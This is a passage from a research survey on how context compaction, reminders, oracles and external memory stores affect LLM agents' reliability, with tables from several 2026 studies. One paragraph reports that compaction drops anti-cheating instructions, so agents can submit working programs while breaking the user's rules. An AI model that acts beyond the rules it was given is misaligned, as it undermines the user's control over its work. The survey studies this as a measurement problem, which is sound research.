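Forty-four of the 270 runs failed. The researchers set aside nine from a faulty scenario and traced each of the other 35 back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Tool results supported 4 of those entries and contradicted 3, and the other 22 had no support.

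But the agent might have made many of these mistakes without a summary. The same model wrote the summaries and chose the actions, so it could have misread the movie request either way. On a separate set of 168 tasks, it failed 15.9 per cent of the time with the full history and 23.2 per cent with summaries. To find out which of the 29 failures summarising caused, an experiment would have to continue each failed run with the full history.

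Min and Chen tested the effect of unsupported entries more directly by deleting them and leaving the rest of the summary unchanged. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points across two models and two benchmarks. This is better evidence that these entries hurt performance, although some of the gain could come from the shorter summary. Deleting the same number of supported entries would be a useful control.

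When an agent follows a false entry in a summary, the error is hard to classify as a retrieval or reasoning failure. The agent has retrieved what its context contains and drawn a reasonable conclusion from it. The faulty reasoning happened earlier, when the model wrote the summary. Showing the agent the original request beside the summary might fix the error, which would then look like a retrieval failure.

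### Long tasks that leave files behind

The losses nearly disappear in some of the longest tests. Salle and colleagues ran agents on three benchmarks that involve reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small models. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 and the GPT models averaged 0.7 to 2.0 at the highest.

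Claude Opus 4.6's and GPT-5.4's scores barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. More compactions can therefore lower scores, but not for every model.

Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the tasks' fixed goals and to the files, which the agent can reread after a compaction. This fits the coding results in *CompAct-Bench*. Salle and colleagues' agents also had time to go back over old work, unlike those in *CompAct-Bench*. The PostTrainBench runs, for example, lasted up to ten hours.

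The research-paper test used three papers with two runs each, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. The scores also leave out runs without a valid submission. Most models still compacted at the highest threshold, so the design compares many compactions with few rather than with none.

In one variant, the agent saved its full history to a file before each compaction, and the summary included the file's location. This made every lost fact recoverable in principle, but it didn't improve scores. Perhaps the agents needed only the summary and their project files, or perhaps they didn't look in the history file when they should have. Checking how often they opened it and what they looked for would help show which explanation is right.

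Compaction can also drop instructions while the score stays stable. To prevent cheating, the program-rebuilding task forbids the agent to copy the original program, use the internet or submit work derived from the original. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. A test of whether the program works would not detect most of these losses, since an agent can build a working program while breaking the user's rules.

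### Search agents that give up less often

Compaction can also make an agent more successful. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web or a fixed collection of documents. As the context grew, the models often gave up or gave a wrong answer that they described as uncertain, long before the context window was full.

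With GLM-4.7, summarising the history whenever it reached a set length raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 51.8 to 60.4 per cent. The table shows the results on BrowseComp, where the gain was largest. The last column is for a method that deletes every tool result except the latest when the context reaches the set length, instead of summarising. The figures for confident wrong answers are 100 minus the sum of the other outcomes.

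| Outcome on BrowseComp, GLM-4.7 | Full history | Summary | Old tool results deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33.8% | 49.0% | 46.0% |
| Gave up, or wrong and unsure | 58.2% | 1.4% | 33.6% |
| No answer before the limit | 0.0% | 41.6% | 10.2% |
| Wrong and confident | 8.0% | 8.0% | 10.2% |
| Average tool calls | 27.7 | 62.8 | 46.3 |

Summarising reduced the share of runs that gave up or answered uncertainly by 56.8 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 15.2 points, and the share of runs with no answer rose by 41.6. On balance, about one in four of the runs that no longer ended in giving up or an uncertain answer found the correct answer, and the others kept searching until they reached the limit of 100 turns.

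The agent also made more than twice as many tool calls, so it may have done better because it searched for longer. Xia and colleagues tried to get the same persistence without changing the history. When a model gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer, they asked it to continue, at most twice per run. The rate of such endings on BrowseComp fell only from 58.2 to 57.8 per cent.

This suggests that something in the accumulated history kept making the model more likely to give up. It doesn't show that extra searching was unimportant, because a model that makes one more search and gives up again has had less chance to succeed than a model that makes 35 more. A fairer control would keep the full history and require the agent to make as many calls as the summarising agent did.

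Xia and colleagues let agents try each question several times, chose an answer by majority vote, and compared accuracy at the same total number of tool calls. The best method of shortening the context still beat the full history on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, its counterpart with a fixed document collection, so extra searching doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit on those two benchmarks. On xbench-DeepSearch, where models gave up less often, several attempts with the full history did as well or better.

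Shortening the context more frequently brought little further gain in accuracy. With Qwen3.5-397B, lowering the threshold from 64,000 to 32,000 tokens cut the rate of giving up or answering uncertainly from 20.2 to 2.4 per cent. Accuracy rose only from 45.0 to 46.6 per cent, which is within the variation between runs, and the share of runs with no answer rose from 16.0 to 38.0 per cent.

Old failures in the history may make models more likely to give up. Xia and colleagues had another model label each step in which the agent was failing repeatedly or making no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with a higher share of such steps more often ended with the agent giving up. But a hard question can cause both the failed searches and the giving up, so this comparison can't establish that the record of failure itself had an effect. Replacing the failed searches with neutral text of the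 same length would test whether it did.

*Lost in the Maze* reports that an agent that periodically summarises its history can also search less. Its agent, built on OpenAI's o3, answered 56 per cent of BrowseComp questions, 8 percentage points more than the next best open-source system, with a quarter to a sixth of the tool calls. But the system also separates searching from reading pages, so the summaries may not explain these results.

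Better results after compaction don't show whether the original problem was retrieval or reasoning. A model that gives up may have overlooked a useful clue among thousands of tokens of search results, or it may have recovered every clue and wrongly concluded that the question had no answer. A summary could help in either case, by making the clue easier to find or by removing the evidence that made the search look hopeless.

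### Deleting past reasoning

Researchers can narrow the test by deleting only one kind of text. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) removed an agent's earlier reasoning but kept its actions and the tool results, so the agent still had the evidence but not the conclusions it had drawn from it.

In one experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash continued an office task from a saved intermediate state. The agent scored 0.872 on a rule-based check of the result, whether it kept all its earlier reasoning or only the latest. Removing only the latest reasoning lowered the score to 0.760, and removing all the reasoning lowered it to 0.675. In a test at a later stage, when the agent had already written the relevant code to disk, removing the reasoning left the score unchanged at 0.759.

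The proposed explanation is that reasoning matters as long as it contains a needed conclusion that is recorded nowhere else. For example, the travel agent might work out at step 60 that only one hotel fits the dates and the budget. If it loses that reasoning before it reserves the hotel, it has to compare all the hotels again. After the reservation, the booking record preserves the result.

The scores are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Another experiment from the same office state scored 0.815 with all reasoning removed, against 0.675 here. That difference of 0.14 between two versions of the same test is larger than the 0.112 lost by removing the latest reasoning. Once the code was on disk, removing reasoning left the score unchanged, but the agent then produced about two and a half times as much new reasoning, probably in part to work out again what it had lost.

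A test with an error message gave a cleaner result. When the message stayed in the history, the agent immediately edited the code in all nine runs. When the researchers hid it, the agent recovered the missing information in all nine runs by running one more command, which produced the same error.

Removing all past reasoning raised the average score on a benchmark of 80 tasks from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100. Most of the gain came from security tasks, where removing a random 5 per cent of reasoning tokens raised the score by 20 points. Such a small random cut seems unlikely to help that much by itself. The unedited runs may have gone unusually badly, or the editing may have changed something besides the amount of reasoning. The average gain is therefore weak evidence that old reasoning harms an agent's performance.

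### Deleting records of failure

The results on search suggest that an agent might do better without its record of failed attempts. Chen and colleagues tested this on planning tasks in *When to Forget*. At saved points in successful runs, they kept a block of failed attempts, replaced it with a summary made from a fixed template, or deleted it. They restored the same state each time and used matched random seeds. The table shows the percentage of continuations that succeeded when they applied one treatment throughout.

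| Model | Keep | Summarise | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.3 | 81.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5 | 80.8 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.9 | 67.7 | 72.6 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 91.9 | 88.3 | 90.1 |

All five models did best when they kept the record. Four of them did worse with the summary than with no record, which again suggests that a poor summary can do more harm than deleting the record. Because the source runs had succeeded, the edits had more chances to spoil a success than to fix a failure, so the sample can't show whether forgetting helps an agent that is stuck.

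The "keep" column also provides the kind of baseline that the main results of *CompAct-Bench* lack. Although gpt-oss-20b had completed all of its source runs, it failed about a quarter of the time when it continued them with nothing changed.

This study includes the run in which the same summary failed at step 15 but worked at step 27. The summary replaced a block that recorded six courses the agent had tried and found unsuitable. At step 15, Qwen3-8B succeeded in all five continuations with the full record, but deleting the block was as harmful as summarising it. From step 17 onwards, it succeeded whether the block was kept, summarised or deleted. At step 27, the summary saved about 8 per cent of the remaining tokens, while deletion made the agent take 12 steps to find a valid course instead of 2.

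The summary listed the six courses and noted that they had been invalid when the agent tried them, so the agent's failure at step 15 is hard to explain by the loss of that information. Perhaps the agent needed a detail from the original tool results, or used the same fact less when it appeared in a different form. Restoring the details one at a time at step 15 could distinguish these explanations.

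### Why shortening helps some agents and hurts others

On BrowseComp, compaction harmed the agents in *CompAct-Bench* but helped those of Xia and colleagues. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of runs and the number of actions allowed. *CompAct-Bench* included only questions that the agent had already answered three times, so there were almost no failures for compaction to fix. It also counted a run as failed if the agent needed extra searches to recover a lost clue. In the study by Xia and colleagues, GLM-4.7 failed on two thirds of the questions with its full history, and after compaction it could search for up to 100 turns.

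The kind of task probably matters too. One hypothesis is that shortening hurts when the remaining work depends on earlier state that the agent can't get back, and helps when the old text is mostly a distraction. Let *n* be the probability that the agent still needs a given fact from the removed text, *k* the probability that the shortened version preserves it correctly, and *r* the probability that the agent otherwise recovers it in time. If the three are independent, the probability of going without a needed fact is

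*n*(1 − *k*)(1 − *r*).

Shortening pays off if it prevents more failures than this loss causes.

In Mittal's account-balance task, the agent may need the current balances at every step and has no file to look them up in, so *n* is close to 1 and *r* is 0. If each update of the carried state were correct 95 per cent of the time, ten updates in a row would all be correct only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). This could explain the faster decline in Mittal's compressed form. The loss is smaller in a web search, because many failed queries are irrelevant to the next one and the agent can usually find a lost page again.

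Several results fit this account. Coding agents could continue from their files, search agents lost more when compaction came later, and the office agent no longer needed its reasoning once the code was on disk. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task also fits, because the shorter history still contained the latest total.

In AppWorld, summaries lowered agents' success even though the agents could query the apps again for nearly everything. An agent looks up a missing fact only if it notices that the fact is missing, and a false entry stated as fact in the summary gives it no reason to look. Recovery may therefore depend as much on how the summary describes missing information as on whether that information still exists.

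A direct test could use four versions of the account-balance task, each run with the full history and with a shortened one. The versions would differ in whether the agent can read the current balances from a file, and in whether the final question is about an old account that has changed since the first step or a new one opened in the last few steps. The hypothesis predicts that shortening the history does the most harm when the account is old and there is no file, and little or none when the account is new. A large drop in performance on new accounts would count against the hypothesis.

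The same task could also test whether errors in the carried state explain Mittal's result. Each time the history was shortened, a program would write the correct balances into the agent's context. If success still fell faster than with the full history, missing or incorrect balances could not be the reason.

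## Supplying the fact again during a run

In re-supply, the researcher states a needed fact again, close to the decision, while the run continues. For example, a program can write the correct balances into the agent's context after every cut. Re-supply can restore a lost fact or draw attention to an unused one. It leaves the earlier history alone, so it avoids the contradictions that arise when a researcher moves a message. But a reminder also interrupts the agent and, depending on its wording, may supply some of the reasoning. So if the travel agent asks for approval after a reminder, its earlier failure to ask may not have been a retrieval failure.

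### Five forms of re-supply

| Form | Message before the booking | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reconsider | "Think again before you continue." | Realise that a rule might apply, find it and apply it |
| Prompt to recall | "Check my earlier instructions before you book." | Find the rule and apply it |
| Original passage | The user's whole message from step 4 | Pick out the rule and apply it |
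| Bare fact | "Any fare above 400 euros needs approval." | Compare the fare with the limit and ask |
| Fact with its implication | "Any fare above 400 euros needs approval, so this booking does too." | Ask |

Each message leaves the agent less to do than the one above it, so the most informative comparisons are between neighbouring messages. If the agent succeeds when given the bare fact but not when prompted to recall it, compaction may have dropped the fact, or the model may have looked for it and failed to find it.

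Repeating even the bare fact tests more than retrieval. The user may have given a dozen instructions by step 69, and by repeating only this one just before the booking, the researcher reveals that it matters now. Working out which instruction applies is part of the agent's reasoning. Repeating all twelve in their original order would restore the facts without that hint.

Few experiments compare similar kinds of reminder. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) does so in simulated conversations where a model has to stay in character. One prompt asked the model to recall its character from the instructions it already had, and another repeated the full description. Repeating the description worked modestly better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant in either of the study's two subgroups. The description was in the context throughout, so the result is consistent with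 the model mostly being able to find it when asked.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tests whether models follow a formatting rule while they do another task. Its reminder states the rule under a prominent heading and ends by asking the model to remember the instructions above. If compliance improves, the design can't show which part was responsible.

### When the reminder includes the implication

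The last message in the table would also help an agent that had the rule but misapplied it, so it doesn't test retrieval alone. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the implication can add when the facts are easy to find.

Their agents investigated simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and one hidden fault. An agent could raise, lower or block a gene's activity and observe the effect on three traits. For 43 of the organisms, a second fault also fitted the initial symptoms, but the available experiments could rule it out. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91 per cent of sessions on these organisms, which put the decisive result in their context, yet only 30 per cent of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis.

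To find out why, the researchers took one session for each of the 43 organisms, cut it just before the diagnosis, and gave the record to seven models with varying amounts of help.

| Help given with the record | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Two possible causes, and the result each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| Two possible causes | 51–74% |
| None | 37–77% |

The predictions spared a model from working out what each cause would do to the organism, so it only had to find an experiment whose result matched one cause and not the other. The records were the same in all three conditions and contained only about 1,000 to 1,500 tokens, so a long history can hardly explain the errors. If the researchers had given the agents only the first kind of help, the jump in accuracy could have wrongly suggested that forgetting had caused the errors.

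The gap between the first two rows reflects both reasoning and easier retrieval, though, because the predictions also show which experiments are decisive. Guessing between two causes would score 50 per cent, so without the predictions, the weakest models may have learned very little from the record.

### A fresh observation with its content hidden

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a reminder needs its content at all. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld. A quarter of the way through each task, they replaced one observation with the observation from two actions earlier, so that the agent saw an outdated view while the household itself stayed as it was. Four actions later, they branched the run in four ways:

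- The agent continued with no intervention.
- The system issued an extra "look" command and showed the agent the result.
- The system issued the same command but hid the result.
- The agent received a request to reconsider its plan, with no new command.

The table compares the two "look" branches with no intervention on the 65 tasks where the researchers could run both from identical histories.

| | Result shown | Result hidden |
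|---|---|---|
| Failures that became successes | 10 | 9 |
| Successes that became failures | 1 | 2 |
| Net gain in tasks | 9 | 7 |
| Gain in success rate | 13.85 points | 10.77 points |
| 95 per cent interval | 4.62 to 23.08 | 1.54 to 20.00 |

Of the ten tasks rescued when the agent could see the result, eight also succeeded when it couldn't. Showing the result added 3.08 points, with an interval from −4.62 to 10.77. That estimate rests on six tasks in which the two branches ended differently. Four of them succeeded only with the result visible, and two only with it hidden.

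For most of the rescued tasks, the current information wasn't necessary, since the interruption alone also rescued them. A researcher who had compared only the first two branches would probably have concluded that outdated information caused the failure and current information fixed it. A rescue after re-supply is therefore weak evidence of a retrieval failure without a branch that repeats the interruption but omits the fact. However, the eight shared rescues don't show that the content had no effect when it was visible, because the interruption and the content may each have been enough to save the run.

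It is unclear why a command with a hidden result should help. The agent may have been repeating itself, and the extra command may have broken the pattern. Changing the history also gives the agent another chance to act differently, but that alone should produce about as many new failures as new successes. If the two were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine rescues and two harms, in either direction, would occur about 7 per cent of the time.

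The estimated benefit of seeing the result depends on the control. On a slightly larger set of 67 tasks, the visible result gained 13.43 points, the hidden result 10.45 and the request to reconsider 1.49. Seeing the result therefore appears to add about 12 points compared with the request to reconsider, but only about 3 compared with the hidden result. Both controls omit the fact, but only the hidden result accounts for the effect of running the extra command.

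Intervening immediately reduced success when the agent's observation had been correct, by 8.96 percentage points with the visible result, 5.97 with the hidden result and 14.93 with the request to reconsider. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a simple predictor to decide when to intervene. Over 300 runs on 75 other tasks, it raised success from 70.33 to 73.33 per cent and did not interrupt any run in which the observation was correct.

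These results come from one small model in one environment, and 65 tasks are too few to rule out a useful contribution from the reminder's content. The design also made a large contribution unlikely. Only one observation was out of date, and the agent had taken four more actions and seen their results before the researchers intervened, so it may already have had the current information. The content should matter much more when the reminder supplies a fact that appears nowhere else in the context, such as an approval rule that compaction dropped.

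### Reminders compared with placebo text

In the clearest placebo experiment, the content did matter. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message. Each reply had to start with the number of records so far, followed by the record's code, the sum of two numbers and a copied word. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate. The model's replies stayed in its history, as they would in an agent run.

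The table shows the effect of adding different texts before every record. The last column gives the chance that a model with no duplicate errors so far makes one at the next step.

| Text added | Runs with a wrong count | Chance of a first duplicate error per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.39% |
| The original rules | 6 of 8 | 14% |
| The codes seen so far | 20 of 20 | 0.19% |
| Irrelevant text | 20 of 20 | 0.48% |

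Listing the codes helped the model recognise duplicates but made it lose count in every run. Repeating the rules led to duplicate errors in every run within 25 steps. Scoring only whole runs would make these reminders look useless or harmful, even though listing the codes improved duplicate recognition as intended.

Serval then tested a reminder of the count. With irrelevant text before every record, 15 of 20 runs had a wrong count. When a program also supplied the last correct count each time, none did. This reminder worked better than neutral text of the same length, so its length can't explain the benefit. A comparison with irrelevant content in the reminder's exact form was inconclusive, which makes other explanations, such as the effect of any short status line, harder to rule out.

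In another test, Serval replaced one count in the model's history with a number that was too high by 10. Without a reminder, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. With the correct count before every later message, it recovered in all 20, usually at the next step. This shows that the model used the number in the reminder, but not that it had failed to retrieve a fact. Its latest reply contained the wrong count, and without the program's count, it would have had to recount more than a hundred records to find the right one.

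Placebo text can also have its own effects. In *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as a financial agent with a mandate that sets its investing style. The mandate appears once at the start or again at every step, and a third version repeats a legal notice of the same length where the repeated mandate would go. The estimated probability that the agent was following its intended style was 66.5 per cent with a single mandate, 62.7 per cent with the notice and 87.3 per cent with the repeated mandate.

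Another measure, deviation from the mandate, differed significantly between the notice and the single mandate (*p* = 0.041). This is weak evidence because it is one of three tests, based on five runs per investing style. The repeated mandate had no significant average effect on deviation because it moved different styles in opposite directions.

Liu gives stronger evidence that a placebo can do harm. Agents whose notes contained irrelevant information made 18 per cent more lookups than agents with no notes, so the loss of useful notes can't explain all of the extra work. The irrelevant information was invented but formatted like real task notes, and the agents may have been trying to check it.

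An agent can also take the expected action without relying on the fact. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested this in 43 cases by removing one record that should decide the agent's action. Without it, three agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but still acted in roughly half of the runs. In the travel booking, a reminder might work because it contains the word "approval", whatever the limit is. The researcher could check by changing the limit to 600 euros in both the original message and the reminder, as long as no step in between mentions the limit. An agent that uses the rule should then book the 520-euro flight without asking.

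### Reminders that a second agent writes

Researchers usually test reminders in working systems to see whether they help agents succeed more often. The component that selects what to repeat often does more than repeat a stored fact. In Jiang and colleagues' ACCORD system, a second agent can repeat earlier evidence, look up missing facts and block the main agent's mistaken actions.

Part of ACCORD is a set of instructions in the main agent's prompt. These include inspecting data instead of guessing its contents and surveying the available tools before starting. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5-mini completed with different parts of the system.

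| Version | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 63.7 | 42.0 |
| Inspect data | 69.6 | 54.2 |
| Survey tools | 61.9 | not reported |
| Both instructions | 72.0 | 60.4 |
| Both instructions and the second agent | 78.0 | 62.6 |

On the harder tasks, 18.4 of the 20.6 points gained came from the two instructions, which tell the agent to gather and inspect information but don't supply any fact again. The other 2.2 points, or about 9 of 417 tasks, came from the second agent, the only part that shows evidence again just before an action. The second agent added 6 points on the normal tasks.

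Even the second agent's contribution can't be attributed to repeating old evidence, because no version of the system does this without also allowing new lookups. By its tenth change to the environment on normal tasks, an agent using ACCORD had read data about 40 times on average, compared with 24 without it. Blocking an action also alerts the agent that something is wrong and gives it another attempt. Isolating the effect of re-supply would require a version in which the second agent shows evidence from the history without looking anything up, and a placebo version that blocks the same actions but shows irrelevant evidence.

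A reminder can easily become a correction, as in one example from the second agent's instructions. The user wants to split a 120-dollar bill equally with three friends, and the main agent is about to send 50 dollars. The second agent calculates the correct share of 30 dollars, blocks the payment and tells the main agent to recalculate. The main agent already had the total and the number of people, so attributing every gain from ACCORD to better access to facts would misclassify this arithmetic error as a retrieval failure.

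Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, remove the stored memory from such a system. Their second agent keeps a bank of facts and past attempts, and at each step it either sends the main agent a reminder or sends nothing. On τ²-Bench, where agents handle customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone completed 55.0 per cent of 278 tasks. The table shows Sonnet's results with several kinds of help from Claude Opus 4.6.

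| Help from the second agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Reminders when it judges them useful | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| The whole memory bank at every step | 58.6% |
| Advice without a memory bank | 60.8% |

Advice without stored memory produced almost all of the gain. The advisor, Opus 4.6, could still see recent messages, so it might have repeated facts from them. But it was also a stronger model than the main agent, and may have reasoned better about the next action. When Opus 4.6 was also the main agent, reminders raised its score by only 2.5 points.

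The table is not enough to show whether reminders are better than advice, because each task ran once per version and differences of two or three points could easily be chance. Advice alone lowered success on the 50 airline tasks from 68 to 62 per cent and raised it on the 114 telecoms tasks from 55.3 to 66.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues did not include a placebo, so part of the gain could also come from the interruptions themselves.

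Wu and colleagues' examples contain both facts and advice. In one airline conversation, the customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary membership. Without help, the main agent paid compensation based on the claim. The second agent told it to rely on the verified records. That message repeated a fact and also settled which of two conflicting claims to believe. Wu and colleagues do not establish when an agent does better with the original words and when with a version adapted to the task.

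### Oracles that supply the current state

An oracle is an always-correct replacement for a component in an experiment. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) uses three oracles in simple games that a program can solve exactly. The state oracle tells the agent the current state of the game before each move. The plan oracle suggests a next step on an optimal route. The third oracle removes the old history and runs only together with the state oracle, because the agent would otherwise not know the current state.

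| Game | What the agent does | What the state oracle supplies | Effect of the oracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListWorld | Removes items from a list by position until it matches a target | The list as it is now | Removing old history helped most |
| TreeWorld | Opens the branches of a tree to find a given value | The known parts of the tree and what is still unexplored | The state helped most |
| GridWorld | Moves across a grid to a goal and avoids holes | The agent's position | The plan helped, the state made little difference, and removing history did harm |

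The state oracle can do more than remind an agent of what has happened, so a gain from it does not necessarily show that agents lose track. Suppose a ListWorld agent has to remove the 3 and the 9 from the list [8, 3, 5, 9, 2], with positions counted from zero. The agent removes position 1, which leaves [8, 5, 9, 2] and moves the 9 from position 3 to position 2. If the agent does not adjust for the shift, it then removes position 3 and loses the 2.

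That agent may have recovered the original list and its own move correctly. Its mistake was in combining them. The state oracle would display [8, 5, 9, 2], so the agent could read off the right position and the error would disappear. The usual test would count this as a retrieval failure, even though the agent had forgotten nothing. The oracle supplied a conclusion that no earlier message contained. The unexplored part of a tree is also a conclusion, because the agent has to compare what it has found with what it has opened.

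GridWorld comes closest to testing a remembered fact because, according to the game's instructions, the agent receives its new position after every move. The state oracle only repeats that information, and it had little effect. This is consistent with the idea that the oracle helps in the other games partly by computing the state for the agent. But the effect may also have been small because a position the agent has just read is very easy to find.

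ACCORD's second agent does something similar in ALFWorld. Before each action, it reports the agent's location, what the agent is carrying, and which containers the agent hasn't visited. The first two may be facts from the history. Listing the unvisited containers requires comparing everything in the room with everywhere the agent has been, so the 7.4-point gain on ALFWorld also mixes memory with bookkeeping.

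The effect of each oracle in *LUMINA* also depended on the model. The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Because larger models succeed more often on the same game, Rakhsha and colleagues chose a difficulty for each model at which it succeeded about 30 per cent of the time in ListWorld and TreeWorld and about 75 per cent in GridWorld. Larger models gained more from the state oracle. On average, removing the history helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. The plan helped models of every size by a similar amount.

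The larger models played longer games and so had more moves to track, which could explain why supplying the state helped them more. This larger benefit doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are worse at remembering or updating the state.

The harm from removing history is harder to attribute to lost facts, because the state oracle supplied everything an ideal player would need. Removing the history also removed the agent's earlier reasoning, including any route it had planned. In GridWorld, an agent without that reasoning has to choose a route again at every move and might switch routes halfway. ListWorld requires less planning, and every Qwen3 and Gemma 3 model did better there without the old history, while GPT-4o started to do worse.

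The conditions also differ in their example games. Rakhsha and colleagues adapted the examples in the prompt to each oracle, because models did worse when the examples didn't match what they saw during play. A model with the state oracle therefore also saw examples of how to use the state. The models are fairly old and ran without extended thinking, which might have helped them replay their earlier moves.

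A further condition in ListWorld could separate memory from computation by repeating the original list and every removal so far, in order, before each move, while leaving the agent to work out the current list. If this helped as much as the state oracle, which supplies the current list, the agent's main difficulty would be recovering the record of its moves. If it helped no more than a placebo and the state oracle still produced a large gain, the agent could recover that record but not reliably work out the current list from it. The same comparison would suit an agent that books travel within a total budget. The program could give it either the price of every booking so far or the amount left to spend.

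## Giving agents with external memory perfect retrieval

An agent can also keep facts outside its context, in a store that it searches when it needs them. An agent that books travel for the same company every week might save the approval rule when the user states it in March and need it in a later conversation in May. Researchers can inspect what such an agent saved and what its search returned, and replace either with the right material.

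### Writing, reading and use

External memory works in three stages. In the writing stage, a program or model selects what to save and in what form. In the reading stage, a search retrieves records from the store and adds them to the model's context. In the use stage, the model answers or acts with those records in its context.

A failure at any stage can cause a missed approval. The store may contain the user's preference for cheap fares but not the approval rule. A search for "flights to Lisbon" may not return the rule. Or the model may receive the rule and book without approval. This last case is a use failure, which can be either an in-context retrieval failure or a reasoning failure.

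Researchers find which stage of an external-memory agent is at fault by replacing one stage after another with an oracle. These oracles supply stored records or original text, whereas those in *LUMINA* gave an agent the state of a game.

| What the model receives | Writing | Reading | Likely fault if the error disappears here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the agent's own search returns | Agent | Agent | None, since this is the normal system |
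| The relevant records from the agent's own store | Agent | Oracle | Reading |
| The relevant passages from the original history | Oracle | Oracle | Writing |

An error that remains in the last row points to use. If the accuracies in the three rows are *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃, then

reading error = *A*₂ − *A*₁

writing error = *A*₃ − *A*₂

use error = 1 − *A*₃.

Suppose an agent's accuracy is 50 per cent at baseline, 75 per cent with an oracle for reading, and 90 per cent with oracles for both reading and writing. Reading then accounts for 25 points of error, writing for 15 and use for 10. These shares always add up to the total error, here 50 points, so their sum is not evidence that each oracle affected only its own stage. The size of each share can also depend on which stage the researcher replaces first.

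### Oracle retrieval and oracle context

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, used this method to study how an agent's memory deteriorates over time. They generated conversations of 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens in all, and planted facts in them, such as the user's library membership number. The conversations also included other people's membership numbers. They ran the oracle conditions on seven memory systems. GPT-6 Luna answered the questions and also managed the memory in systems that needed a model to do so.

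The oracles return the right fact together with the competing ones without marking which is right, so the model still has to tell the user's number from the uncle's. Even so, Luna got at most 3 per cent of questions wrong when it received the relevant passages from the original history. Nearly all the other errors occurred because it hadn't received those passages in their original form.

The simplest system stores every exchange word for word and searches by similarity of meaning. It can't make writing errors, so it also serves as a check on the method. With this system, Luna's accuracy on questions about single facts fell from 99 per cent at session 8 to 62 per cent at session 50. When Luna was given the original passages, its accuracy at session 50 was 98 per cent. The two session 50 figures may not cover exactly the same questions, but if they did, errors in reading from the store would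 account for about 36 of the 38 points by which Luna fell short of 100 per cent.

Another system keeps the latest session and merges older ones into a summary. With Luna, 97 per cent of the planted facts were missing from this memory at session 50, so the 2 per cent accuracy was due to a failure in writing to memory.

The table shows accuracy on single facts at session 50 for a weaker and a stronger model.

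| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 8% | 94% |
| Word-for-word store with a search | 58% | 62% |
| Notebook that the model edits itself | 19% | 87% |
| Latest session and a summary of older ones | 7% | 2% |

Using the stronger model improved results a great deal when it had the whole history or edited its own notes, but hardly at all when it saw only what a search retrieved. GPT-4o mini was also close to its limit of 128,000 tokens when given the whole history.

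Giving a model only clean evidence understates its errors at the use stage. Zhu and colleagues therefore also mixed the original passages into whatever the model had received from its own memory. At session 50, the use error rose from 2 to 20 per cent with Mem0, a system that stores short facts extracted from conversations, and from 3 to 14 per cent with the summary-based memory. It stayed at 2 per cent with the word-for-word store. An oracle that supplies only relevant text would have missed most of these errors, because it removes the misleading records as well as the need to search.

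Zhu and colleagues say their results should be read as pointing to a stage worth repairing, "not as an exact causal decomposition". The subtraction assumes that an oracle never lowers accuracy. If a stage's estimate is clearly negative, they report an anomaly instead of assigning that stage a share.

### The same wrong answer from different faults

One of their questions asked which banking service the user's budget app works with. The user's app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank. Another person, Alex, used CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. Six of the seven memory systems led Luna to answer StarlingBank.

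Oracle retrieval corrected three of the six, including the word-for-word store. The other three needed the original passages. Mem0, one of these, had saved the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was, and had saved nothing that linked ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. The other two were summaries that no longer mentioned ZephyrBank. Summaries go into the context whole, so oracle retrieval had no search to replace.

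The word-for-word store shows why it isn't enough to check whether the right answer reached the model. Its search returned the sentences about both banks and the name of the user's app, but left out the exchanges that identified CoinWatch as Alex's. As a result, the sentence about StarlingBank seemed to continue the user's own story. Someone checking only for the word "ZephyrBank" would have found it in the search results and attributed the error to the model's reasoning instead of retrieval.

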